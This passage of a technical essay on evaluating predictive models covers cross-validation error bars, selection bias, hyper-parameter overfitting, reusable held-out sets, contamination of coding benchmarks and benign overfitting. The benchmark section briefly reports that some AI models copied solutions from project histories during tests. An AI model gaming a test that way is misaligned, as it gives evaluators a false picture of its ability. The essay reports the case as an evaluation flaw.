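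A classifier that is right 80% of the time will rarely score exactly 80% on 1,000 held-out items. If the items are independent, the score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many items.

Comparing two classifiers on the same items is often easier than measuring the accuracy of either one, because only the items that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference between their scores. If two classifiers are each 80% accurate and make independent errors, exactly one is right on 32% of the items. On a 1,000-item test, the difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If exactly one is right on only 5% of the items, the standard deviation is 0.7 points.

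Less of the noise cancels when the models are very different and data are scarce. Betancourt (2015), in *A Unified Treatment of Predictive Model Comparison*, simulated sets of 12 points scattered around either a constant or a fourth-degree polynomial. He fitted each model to data from the other source, so that one was too rigid and the other too flexible, and compared estimates of the log score with its true value. One estimate came from fitting the model to six points, scoring it on the other six and doubling the result. Another came from cross-validation with two points left out at a time. Both were noisy and substantially biased. The even split was especially poor for the polynomial, which had six parameters, including the width of the scatter, but only six points to estimate them from. The model being scored therefore overfitted much more than one trained on all 12 points.

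Cross-validation uses every observation as test data, but this makes the remaining noise hard to measure. Each observation also helps train the models that predict others, so the n errors are related. The usual error bar divides their standard deviation by √n, as if they were independent. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, tested these error bars on simulated yes-or-no outcomes, with 90 observations and 1,000 inputs, only four of which affected the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate.

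Very little dependence is enough to cause this. If two errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean of n errors is

(variance of one error / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The usual formula leaves out the second factor. In this simulation it understated the variance by a factor of 2.65, which for n = 90 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.02. A single run of cross-validation cannot supply the correction because it gives no unbiased estimate of the variance. Bates and colleagues repeated cross-validation on many subsamples, which gave intervals with roughly the right coverage in many of their examples.

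They also proved that, in a least-squares fit with normal errors, the cross-validation estimate contains no information about whether this particular fit has a higher or lower true error than is typical for the same inputs. Given the inputs, the coefficients are independent of the residuals. The fitted model's true error depends only on the coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals. If the measurements were repeated at the same inputs, cross-validation on the new data would estimate the old model's error just as well.

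Cross-validation is better at estimating a fitting procedure's average error over many training sets than the error of one fitted model. This makes it useful for choosing between procedures. A modeller who wants to know how well one finished model predicts should score it on separate held-out data and not refit it afterwards.

### The best of many scores

Suppose 100 classifiers are all 80% accurate and make independent errors on the same 1,000 held-out items. Their scores vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 1.26 points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top classifier scores about 83.2%. On new items it would score about 80%. The table shows how far the top classifier's score exceeds its true accuracy, in percentage points.

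| Equally good classifiers | 1,000 held-out items | 10,000 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of classifiers and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. It is also smaller if the classifiers make many of the same errors. If half the variance of each score comes from items that are hard or easy for all of them, the excess for 100 classifiers on 1,000 items falls from 3.2 to 2.2 points.

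Choosing the top scorer does no harm in this example, since all the candidates are equally good. But suppose one of the 100 is really 82% accurate. On 1,000 items, it scores highest only about one time in five, because the luckiest of the other 99 usually beats it. On 10,000 items, it nearly always scores highest. So noise and repeated use together limit even the weaker form of the claim.

### Overfitting with hyper-parameters

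Tuning hyper-parameters is also a search for the highest held-out score, and it can have unlimited candidates. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that this search can produce the same pattern as ordinary overfitting. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 64 points each and tuned a classifier on each set to minimise its cross-validated error. The cross-validated error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose.

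Cawley and Talbot next compared two versions of kernel ridge regression, which extends ridge regression to fit curves by comparing new inputs with the training inputs. One version has a single width, which determines how near two inputs must be to count as similar. The other has a separate width for each input variable. These widths can all be equal, so the second version's best setting is at least as good as the first's. They tuned both versions on 13 standard data sets by minimising the sum of squared leave-one-out errors. Four of the results are below.

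| Data set | Training examples | Inputs | Leave-one-out error, one width | Leave-one-out error, separate widths | Test error, one width | Test error, separate widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 170 | 13 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| Waveform | 400 | 21 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| German | 700 | 20 | 228.3 | 221.7 | 23.5% | 25.8% |
| Image | 1,300 | 18 | 74.1 | 44.5 | 3.0% | 2.2% |

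Separate widths lowered the leave-one-out error on 11 of the 13 data sets but raised the test error on 10. Separate widths were significantly better on new data only for the image set, which has many more examples than the other three in the table. Gaussian processes tuned by marginal likelihood often showed the same pattern, so the prequential score can be overfitted too.

The stronger form of the claim clearly fails here. Choosing settings by leave-one-out error still overfitted on the heart data, even though there were only 14 numbers to set (13 widths and the strength of the penalty). Cawley and Talbot had found earlier that adding a penalty to the selection criterion helped somewhat. They also suggest stopping the search early, averaging over several settings, or tuning fewer hyper-parameters.

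A biased score can be better for tuning than an unbiased one. A score that is always too high by the same amount still has its minimum in the right place, while the minimum of an unbiased score with a large variance moves from one data set to the next.

### Nested cross-validation

Even when tuning works well, the score that guided it is too optimistic to report. Nested cross-validation gives a fairer estimate by repeating the tuning inside each fold:

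1. Split the data into, say, ten parts and set one aside.
2. Run the whole tuning process on the other nine, using cross-validation within them to compare settings.
3. Fit a model to the nine parts with the best setting and score it on the tenth.
4. Repeat this for each part and average the ten scores.

The ten rounds may choose different settings. Their average score estimates how well tuning and fitting together predict unseen data, so it includes any harm from overfitting the hyper-parameters, but the procedure does not prevent that harm. Stone used the same procedure on his satellite data, leaving each satellite out of both the choice of coefficients and the fit. Bates and colleagues also use the name nested cross-validation for their method of calculating error bars, which has a different purpose. With 20 candidate settings and ten inner folds, the procedure described here takes about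 2,000 fits.

A common shortcut is to tune once on all the data and then cross-validate with the chosen settings. Cawley and Talbot compared this with the nested procedure, using the one-width model, which has only two hyper-parameters. The shortcut gave a lower error estimate on all 13 data sets, including 3.7% instead of 4.3% on the thyroid data and 26.3% instead of 27.5% on the breast cancer data. These gaps are as large as many of the differences between competing algorithms.

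Another shortcut, common in published comparisons, is to tune a model on the first five versions of a data set and use the median settings for all the versions. Cawley and Talbot found no significant difference between three classifiers when they tuned each one separately for every version. When they used the median settings for just one of the three, it falsely appeared significantly better than the other two.

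The same rule applies to every step that uses the outcomes, such as choosing which inputs to include. A modeller who picks the inputs using all the data and cross-validates only the final fit leaks information from each held-out part into the model.

### A reusable held-out set

Nested cross-validation requires a tuning process that a program can repeat, so it cannot account for a person who looks at one result, has an idea, and tries something new on the same held-out data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of how misleading this can be. In the example, 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-out items each had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. An analyst kept the attributes that correlated noticeably with the label, in the same direction,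 in both sets. A simple vote among 500 of these attributes scored 63% on the held-out set.

The result follows from how the attributes were chosen. Each has a correlation of at least 0.01 with the held-out labels, because that was the condition for choosing it, and the average is about 0.015. One such attribute is almost useless, but the sum of 500 has a mean of about 7.6 in the direction of the right answer (500 times the average correlation) and a standard deviation of 22.4 (√500). The mean is therefore 0.34 standard deviations above zero, so if the sum is treated as normal, it gives the right answer 63% of the time.

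To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues put an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst may use the training data freely but can only ask Thresholdout for averages, such as the accuracy of a classifier. It answers as follows:

- It computes the average on both sets and checks whether they differ by more than a threshold, such as 0.04, with a little random noise added.
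- If they do not, it returns the training average, which tells the analyst almost nothing new about the held-out data.
- If they do, the analyst has overfitted. The algorithm returns the held-out average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
- Once the budget runs out, it gives no more answers.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that replacing any one held-out item would hardly change the probability of any answer. Anything the analyst builds from the answers can therefore depend only slightly on chance features of the held-out set. The number of questions the analyst can ask grows exponentially with the size of that set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

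In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the held-out set, and its reported accuracies were off by at most about 0.04. When 20 attributes carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. To guarantee answers within 0.04 with 95% confidence for 1,000 questions and a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 100 million held-out items. The experiment succeeded with 10,000 items because it used less noise than the proof requires.

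### Public test sets after years of use

For years, researchers have chosen among image classifiers by their scores on the same few public test sets, which ought to have caused severe overfitting. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs. They drew new images from the original sources and followed the original instructions for selecting and labelling them.

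Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, much more than the sampling error of about one point. Yet the models kept almost the same order, and the newer models' advantage grew. Each extra point of accuracy on the old set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If the newer models owed their scores to overfitting the old test set, their advantage should have shrunk on the new one.

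Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The comparison can't rule out some overfitting that inflated all the old scores equally, but that would not change the ranking. The old scores therefore ranked the models reliably but were poor predictions of their accuracy on new photographs.

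Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides evidence from many more test sets. It scores each entry on two random parts of the test data. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout, but their scores on the private part, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little or no sign of overfitting in most of them. Even among the top 10% of entries, any effect of overfitting on accuracy was typically below one percentage point.

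The size of the test sets explains part of this. The most popular of the accuracy competitions had 35,247 entries, but its public part contained 249,344 items. Even if all the entries had been 80% accurate with independent errors, the best public score would have been only about 0.3 percentage points too high. Real entries probably share many errors, since competitors use the same standard software, and this would make the excess smaller. Another competition had 24,263 entries and a public part of only 3,171 items. The same calculation gives an excess of nearly 3 points there, but the best entries did slightly better on the private part than on the public part.

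This evidence supports the weaker form of the claim for large test sets and models whose scores differ by more than the noise. It is less reassuring for small test sets. One of the outlier competitions had 90 items in the public part of its test set.

### Benchmarks in the training data

Contamination, in which test items get into the training data, is a worse problem than repeated use of a test set because the items influence the model's parameters directly, not only the choice among models. The score then partly measures fit to data the model has already seen, so it again overstates how well the model predicts unseen data. Language models are especially prone to contamination because they learn from huge collections of public text that may include published tests and their answers.

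The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model has to fix a real fault, and hidden tests then check its code. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment that used one model to generate questions about the problems for three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, so those problems must have been in their training data. In one case Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identifier.

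Many of the hidden tests were also faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. A model that solved everything except these 82 problems would score 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Near that limit, a higher score may mean only that a model has seen more of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning referred to the release notes for a later version of the software.

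Brand and Denain reached a similar verdict in their review for the research organisation Epoch AI, which rated the benchmark's contamination risk as high. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination on SWE-Bench Pro and recommended it as a replacement. It withdrew this recommendation in July 2026, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too, mostly because of bad tests or unclear instructions.

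Answers can also leak during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting all history after each problem's date and blocking network access. Changing the test environment can't remove what a model has already learned in training, so OpenAI favours problems that experts write privately.

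### Time series, groups and copies

Held-out data can also contain information about the training data because the two are related. Suppose a quantity varies from day to day with variance 1, and its correlation between two days is 0.9 for neighbouring days, 0.9² for days two apart, and so on. Leave-one-out predicts each day from the days on both sides, with an expected squared error of 0.10. A forecaster has only past days to work from, and the best possible forecast has an expected squared error of 0.19 for the next day and 0.77 for a week ahead, more than seven times the leave-one-out figure.

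The remedy is to split the data to match how people will use the model. For forecasts a week ahead, the modeller trains on the data up to some date, scores the forecast for a week later, then moves the date forward and repeats. This is the prequential score with a longer lead time. If the task is to fill long gaps in a record, the modeller should leave out blocks of similar length. For maps, the blocks are regions.

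Records often come in groups, such as several scans of each patient. A random split puts scans of the same patient in both the training and held-out sets, so a model can score well by recognising the patient. If people will use the model on new patients, all of a patient's records should stay in the same set. If they will use it on patients already in the training data, it should be tested by predicting a patient's later records from the earlier ones. The same reasoning applies to words from one article, which is why deleted interpolation went wrong on clumpy text when single words were deleted.

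Exact copies are the extreme case of dependence between records. If every record appears twice, a nearest-neighbour method with k = 1 has a leave-one-out error of zero, however noisy the outcomes are. The modeller should remove the copies before splitting the data, or at least keep all copies of a record on the same side of the split. Near-copies, such as edited versions of one article, need the same treatment but are harder to find.

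Splitting by groups removes this bias, but the score is still noisy when there are few groups. One of the outliers that Roelofs and colleagues found had about 4,000 test items from only seven people. If any two results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for the variance of a mean makes these items equivalent to about 69 independent ones. An accuracy near 80% would then have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, instead of the 0.6 that 4,000 independent items would give. Reducing it much would require data from more people.

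Betancourt says that the structure of some time series, networks and hierarchical data rules out held-out scoring. Holding out whole blocks or groups makes it possible in many such cases, but this requires parts of the data that are nearly independent of each other, and a densely connected network may have none.

### A future unlike the past

Held-out scores cannot show how a model will perform after a change that is not in the data, however the data are split. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.7 is ideal for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If someone replaces the coin with a fair one, the model scores 0.087 worse per toss than the true probability would, as calculated earlier. Even a million held-out tosses of the old coin would not reveal this loss.

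Even a small change in the data can lower a model's accuracy. Recht and colleagues tried hard to reproduce the original test sets, but accuracy still fell by more than ten points on ImageNet.

A modeller can use old data to test how well a model predicts after the kinds of change that have happened before. With records from ten hospitals, the modeller can hold out each hospital in turn. With records from ten years, they can fit the model to the first nine and test it on the last. If only the mix of inputs will change, and the modeller knows how, they can correct the score by giving more weight to the held-out items that will become more common. Reweighting fails for kinds of input that are missing from the old data. It also fails if the same inputs begin to lead to different outcomes. The modeller then has to keep scoring the model's predictions as new outcomes arrive, and can detect the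 change only after some of those predictions have been wrong.

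## Models that fit their training data perfectly and still predict well

The degree-nine polynomial in the running example passes through all ten training points and predicts badly. Many large neural networks also reach zero training error, even when some of the training labels are wrong, yet they predict new data well. A close fit alone therefore doesn't explain why the polynomial predicts badly.

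*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) made this objection famous. The researchers trained image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing some or all of the labels with random ones. The networks fitted the altered labels perfectly, with no change to the training settings. As the share of random labels approached 100%, the error on new images rose to 90%, the error rate expected from random guessing among ten categories.

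*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out why this was puzzling. One classical explanation is that a learning method predicts well because it can produce only fairly simple rules. Such a method could not reproduce random labels, so its training error on them would be high. These networks reproduced random labels easily, yet they predicted well when trained on the true labels, even without explicit regularisation.

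Training error was close to zero with both true and random labels, so it could not show which networks had learned anything about images, but the error on held-out images did.

### Adding a thousand useless inputs

Even linear regression can fit its training data perfectly and still predict well. If we model y in the same ten measurements as a slope times x, with no constant, least squares gives a slope of 0.998. We then add 1,000 further inputs to each measurement, all random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/1,000. The model now has 1,001 coefficients and only ten points to fit, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit every point exactly. Of these, the smallest-norm fit has the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

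This fit has a slope of about 0.996. Because x is large, a slope near 1 accounts for most of y, whereas the random inputs would need much larger coefficients to do the same. The random inputs account only for the remaining error, and there are so many of them that each needs only a tiny coefficient. A new measurement comes with new random inputs, unrelated to the old ones, and their contributions largely cancel out. They typically shift the prediction by 0.03, which is small compared with a measurement error of about 0.35.

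Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2018), in *Optimal ridge penalty for real-world high-dimensional data can be zero or negative*, proved that adding random inputs has the effect of a ridge penalty, even when no penalty is explicitly added. As the number of random inputs grows, with their total variance fixed at λ, the predictions of the smallest-norm fit approach those of ridge regression on the original inputs with penalty λ, which is 1 here.

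### Double descent

Using fewer random inputs does more harm. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error that normally distributed random inputs add to a new prediction in this example.

| Random inputs | Fits all ten points | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 0.21 |
| 4 | no | 0.36 |
| 7 | no | 0.97 |
| 11 | yes | 1.09 |
| 20 | yes | 0.35 |
| 100 | yes | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | yes | 0.03 |

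In this pattern, which researchers call double descent, a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, rises to a peak when the model is just large enough to fit every training point, and then falls again. The first fall is missing from the table because the added inputs are useless. With nine random inputs there is exactly one perfect fit, and it often needs huge coefficients. More inputs allow many perfect fits, and the one with the smallest coefficients has smaller coefficients than the nine-input fit.

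Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the curve for p uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Let γ = p/n, let σ² be the noise variance and let r² be the sum of the squared true coefficients. In large samples, the expected squared error beyond the noise itself is

σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1, and r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1.

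With σ² = 1 and r² = 5, this error is 1.0 at γ = 0.5, 9.0 at 0.9, 10.5 at 1.1 and 3.5 at 2. It then rises slowly towards 5, the error from always predicting zero. The noise term keeps falling as p grows, but the fit also loses the signal by spreading it over too many inputs. So in this case the error in the second descent never falls as low as that of a model with few inputs. The example with 1,000 random inputs does better because its signal lies in one input with a high variance.

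A second descent can appear even when there is nothing to learn. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) points out that with r² = 0 only the noise term remains, and that term falls towards zero as inputs are added. A model of share returns then converges on the historical average, so its improving forecasts are not evidence that it has found a pattern in the market.

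### When fitted noise does little harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the smallest-norm fit comes close to the best possible linear prediction despite fitting all the noise. The answer depends on how the variance of the inputs is divided among uncorrelated directions. Up to constant factors, the fitted noise adds an error of

σ² × (k/n + n/R).

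Here k is the number of high-variance directions, in which the fit estimates coefficients much as ordinary regression does. The remaining directions have low variance and absorb the rest of the noise. R is the effective number of these low-variance directions, calculated as the square of their total variance, divided by the sum of their squared variances. If they all have the same variance, R equals the number of them.

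In the example, k = 1, n = 10 and R = 1,000, so the two terms are 0.1 and 0.01. The first is the ordinary error from estimating a slope from ten points, and the second is the error added by fitting the points perfectly. Both terms approach zero as data accumulate only if k becomes small compared with n and R becomes large compared with n.

To preserve the signal, the total variance of all the inputs, divided by the largest variance in any direction, must also be small compared with n. If each of the 1,000 random inputs had a variance of 1 instead of 1/1,000, the hidden penalty would be 1,000, the slope would fall to 0.28, and the model would predict 2.8 at x = 10. It would still pass through all ten training points.

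These conditions are demanding. If each direction has half the variance of the one before, R is 3 no matter how many directions (k) are set aside, so the harm never vanishes. With infinitely many directions and a fixed pattern of variances, the harm vanishes only if the variances fall just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Bartlett and colleagues find a much wider range of harmless cases when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n. The constants in their bounds are unspecified, so the theorem gives conditions for the harm to vanish but can't be used to predict a particular model's error.

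The answer can also change if the fit minimises something other than the sum of squared coefficients. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that when the fit minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, normally distributed inputs can give very different results from other inputs.

### How training selects one perfect fit

Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, can find the smallest-norm fit without an explicit penalty on the norm. It lowers the training error in small steps. In linear regression, each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the coefficients. If the coefficients start at zero, they always remain such a sum, and the smallest-norm fit is the only perfect fit with that form. This preference, which comes from the training method, is called implicit regularisation.

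The starting point matters as much as the method. Suppose the coefficients of the 1,000 random inputs start at random values with a standard deviation of 1. Gradient descent again reaches a perfect fit, but it never changes the part of the coefficients that has no effect on the ten training points. That part adds an error of about 1.0 to a new prediction, instead of 0.03, even though the model, the data and the training error are the same.

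The term stretches the usual meaning of regularisation, because this preference only selects among equally close fits to the training data and does not loosen the fit.

Hastie and colleagues link the linear theory directly to neural networks. Some very large networks change their parameters so little in training that a linear model approximates them well, and gradient descent then finds the smallest-norm parameter change that fits the data. But the linear theory takes features as given, and many useful networks learn their own. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) also attributes double descent in networks to implicit regularisation, but notes that it is hard to establish what kind of simplicity training favours in each setting.

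### Scoring perfect fits

Most of the criteria discussed so far run into problems when a model fits its training data perfectly. The table compares three models of the ten measurements. The AIC rows assume a known noise variance of 0.13.

| | Line through zero | Degree-nine polynomial | Line plus 1,000 random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error (root mean square) | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| AIC, counting coefficients | 11 | 20 | 2,002 |
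| AIC, with effective parameters | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| Leave-one-out error (root mean square) | 0.38 | 21 | 0.38 |

Training error is the same for the two perfect fits, so it cannot show which predicts better. AIC with a penalty based on the number of coefficients ranks the model with random inputs last by a huge margin, although that model predicts about as well as the line. If the penalty uses the effective number of parameters instead, the two perfect fits tie, because that number is n for every perfect fit.

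The tie is correct because this version of AIC estimates how well a model predicts new measurements at the old inputs. At those inputs, every perfect fit predicts the old measurements. The old and new measurements have independent errors, each with variance σ², so the expected squared difference between them is 2σ². Perfect fits differ only in their predictions at new inputs. With 1,000 random inputs, the expected squared error at new inputs is about 1.1σ², lower than the 2σ² at the old ones.

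Leave-one-out does test predictions at new inputs. The ordinary shortcut formula gives 0/0 for a perfect fit, but Hastie and colleagues showed how to avoid this. Let K be the n × n matrix whose entries measure the similarity of each pair of training inputs. In linear regression K = XXᵀ, where each row of X holds the inputs of one observation. For ridge regression with penalty λ,

residual i = λ[(K + λI)⁻¹y]ᵢ and 1 − hᵢᵢ = λ[(K + λI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

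The leave-one-out error is the first divided by the second, so the factor λ cancels. Letting λ go to zero then gives

leave-one-out error i = (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

This is the formula for Gaussian processes from earlier, without the noise. It holds for the smallest-norm fit with any kernel for which K has an inverse. For the last of the ten measurements, the model with random inputs has a training residual of 0 and a leave-one-out error of about 0.33.

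A modeller could instead derive a penalty for models that fit their training data perfectly. In *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023) note that AIC and BIC assume far more data than parameters. Their criterion approximates the marginal likelihood when the model fits every point exactly. It depends on how probable the prior makes the chosen fit and how sensitive the predictions are to the parameters, but not on a simple parameter count. It is difficult to apply to a network trained by gradient descent, which has only an implicit prior.

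Even formulas that set a penalty directly can rely on held-out predictions. In *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, Timmermans and Alvarez (2026) calculate the best penalty, λ, from the noise variance and other quantities. When the unpenalised model fits perfectly, its training error is zero whatever that variance is, so they estimate the variance by twofold cross-validation.

### Zero and negative penalties

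If hidden regularisation is already strong enough, an explicit penalty may not help. Kobak and colleagues found this with data from the livers of 64 rats. They used the activity of 3,116 genes to predict each of ten chemical measurements, and chose the ridge penalty by tenfold cross-validation. With only 50 randomly chosen genes, a penalty clearly improved predictions. With all the genes, the smallest penalty they tried was the best for five of the ten measurements and close to the best for another four. The scores are noisy because there were only 64 rats, but they saw the same effect in other genetic data sets.

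The best penalty can be negative. In a simulation with 64 observations and 1,000 correlated inputs, it was −150, because the hidden penalty was too strong and a negative one cancelled part of it. In the running example, suppose the 1,000 random inputs have a total variance of 100. The hidden penalty reduces the slope to 0.79, and an explicit penalty of −60 raises it to about 0.9. The fit then overshoots the training points instead of passing through them. If the penalty is too negative, the coefficients become extremely large.

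Leave-one-out can find such penalties. Patil, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, proved that when n and p grow in proportion, the leave-one-out error converges to the true prediction error over a range of penalties that includes zero and negative values. Choosing the penalty with the lowest leave-one-out error therefore leads to the best penalty in that range. Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, extended the result to models that are slightly wrong and tested it on simulated data. Each data set had 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, so no method could have an expected squared error below 1.

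| Inputs | Error, smallest-norm or least-squares fit | Error, ridge tuned by leave-one-out | Average penalty chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 11.67 | 1.41 | 0.8 |
| 110 | 11.05 | 1.50 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 2.09 | 1.37 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.14 | 1.14 | −0.9 |
| 4,000 | 1.13 | 1.12 | −4.7 |

Tuning the penalty nearly removed the peak near 100 inputs, so double descent here results largely from leaving the penalty at zero. The tuned models' errors were close to those with the best possible penalty throughout. But with 1,000 inputs or more, the tuned penalty hardly mattered, and a negative penalty improved on a perfect fit by only about 1%.

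The sign of the best penalty depends on which directions carry the signal. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, Hastie and colleagues show that the best λ is σ²γ/r², which is always positive, so the perfect fit is never best. When high-variance directions carry the signal, as in the simulations above, the best penalty can be zero or negative. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove that when new data come from the same source as the training data, a negative penalty can be best only if inputs outnumber observations. If the source changes, a negative penalty can be best even with fewer inputs than observations. Leave-one-out would not detect that case, because it scores predictions only on data from the old source.

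*On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) reports that a zero or negative penalty also helped certain two-layer neural networks, which is some evidence that the effect extends beyond linear models.

### Early stopping

A modeller can also stop gradient descent before it reaches a perfect fit. This works because training fits high-variance directions first. In the example with 1,000 random inputs of total variance 1, suppose each step multiplies each training point's residual by its inputs, adds up the results, and moves the coefficients by 1/400 of that sum. Two steps recover more than 99% of the slope. After ten steps, the model has used the random inputs to fit only 2.5% of the errors that the slope leaves. After 1,000 steps, it has fitted 92% of them.

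Stopping training early makes little difference with 1,000 random inputs, because a perfect fit is nearly harmless there. It matters much more with 20, where a perfect fit adds a typical error of 0.35 and stopping after ten steps keeps the added error below 0.01.

Early stopping is closely related but not identical to ridge regression. A ridge penalty of 40 would limit the random inputs to about the same share of the misses as stopping after ten steps does, but it would also shrink the slope to 0.90.

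The number of steps is a hyper-parameter that can't be chosen by training error, which always improves with more steps. The usual solution is to score the model on held-out data at intervals during training and keep the version with the best score. This choice determines how closely the model fits its training data, and whether it reaches zero error. Hastie and colleagues expect cross-validation to work as well for choosing the stopping point as for choosing a ridge penalty, but they did not prove it. They draw a similar lesson from boosting, which builds a predictor by adding many simple rules one at a time. Practitioners often ran boosting until the training error was zero, but it can overfit, so the number of rounds needs tuning too.

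### Whether these effects need new theory

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that there was no need to rethink how models generalise, contrary to the title of the 2016 paper. He reproduces the effects with much simpler models. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that increases with the power of x, fits simple data sensibly but can also fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process fits CIFAR-10 images with noisy labels perfectly and still predicts reasonably well, as the networks did.

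Wilson's explanation is that a model can be as flexible as one likes if it also prefers simple solutions. He calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard limit on what the model can represent. A long-established inequality makes this precise. For error rates, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)],

where P is the prior probability of the rule that training selected. The prior must be fixed before seeing the data, but it can favour rules with short descriptions. What counts is the simplicity of the selected rule, and the number of other rules that the model could have represented does not matter.

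Suppose a network makes no errors on 50,000 training images and a program can compress it to 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits). With δ = 0.05, the inequality limits its true error to about 24%. A second network, which might have the same number of parameters, could also reach zero training error by memorising 50,000 random labels from ten categories. Describing that network would take about 166,000 bits, and the limit would exceed 100%, so the inequality would give no guarantee.

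Wilson makes a good case that neural networks are not the only models that can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. But the inequality applies to a rule after training has found it, and does not explain why gradient descent finds compressible rules in networks that could represent so many others. Wilson himself thinks neural networks are still distinctive in some ways, including how they learn their own features.

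Wilson's argument also applies to the marginal likelihood. In a well-known textbook example, the marginal likelihood is highest for a polynomial of intermediate degree, but Wilson attributes this to a prior that is the same for every coefficient. With a prior that makes smaller coefficients more likely on higher powers, the marginal likelihood can be highest for an arbitrarily high degree. So a model's prequential score can't be judged from its number of parameters either.

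Held-out data give a much tighter limit on error than compression does, and they require no assumption about simplicity. The trained network is a single fixed rule when it is tested on held-out images, so P = 1. With 10,000 images, the same inequality adds only 1.2 percentage points to the observed error.

### What the objection defeats

Models that fit their training data perfectly and still predict well disprove the rule that zero training error means bad predictions. The case for judging models by their predictions never depended on that rule. The optimism formula implies only that training error understates a flexible model's true error, which may still be low. In the example, the formula gives the same optimism for the polynomial and the model with random inputs, but only the polynomial predicts badly.

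The objection is stronger against the idea that good prediction requires a training objective that rewards prediction on unseen data. Gradient descent can produce an excellent predictor by minimizing training error, with no penalty or held-out score in the objective. Its success then depends on whether the preferences built into the method suit the data, which a modeller can't tell from training error. Those preferences aren't always enough, since the language models that trained repeatedly on the same text predicted much better with strong weight decay.

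## The best predictor and the true model

In the running example, a line plus 1,000 useless inputs predicts left-out points as well as the line alone, so leave-one-out can't show whether those inputs are related to y. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants predictions, but someone who wants to know what determines y may need a different score or different data.

### A hundred-sided die

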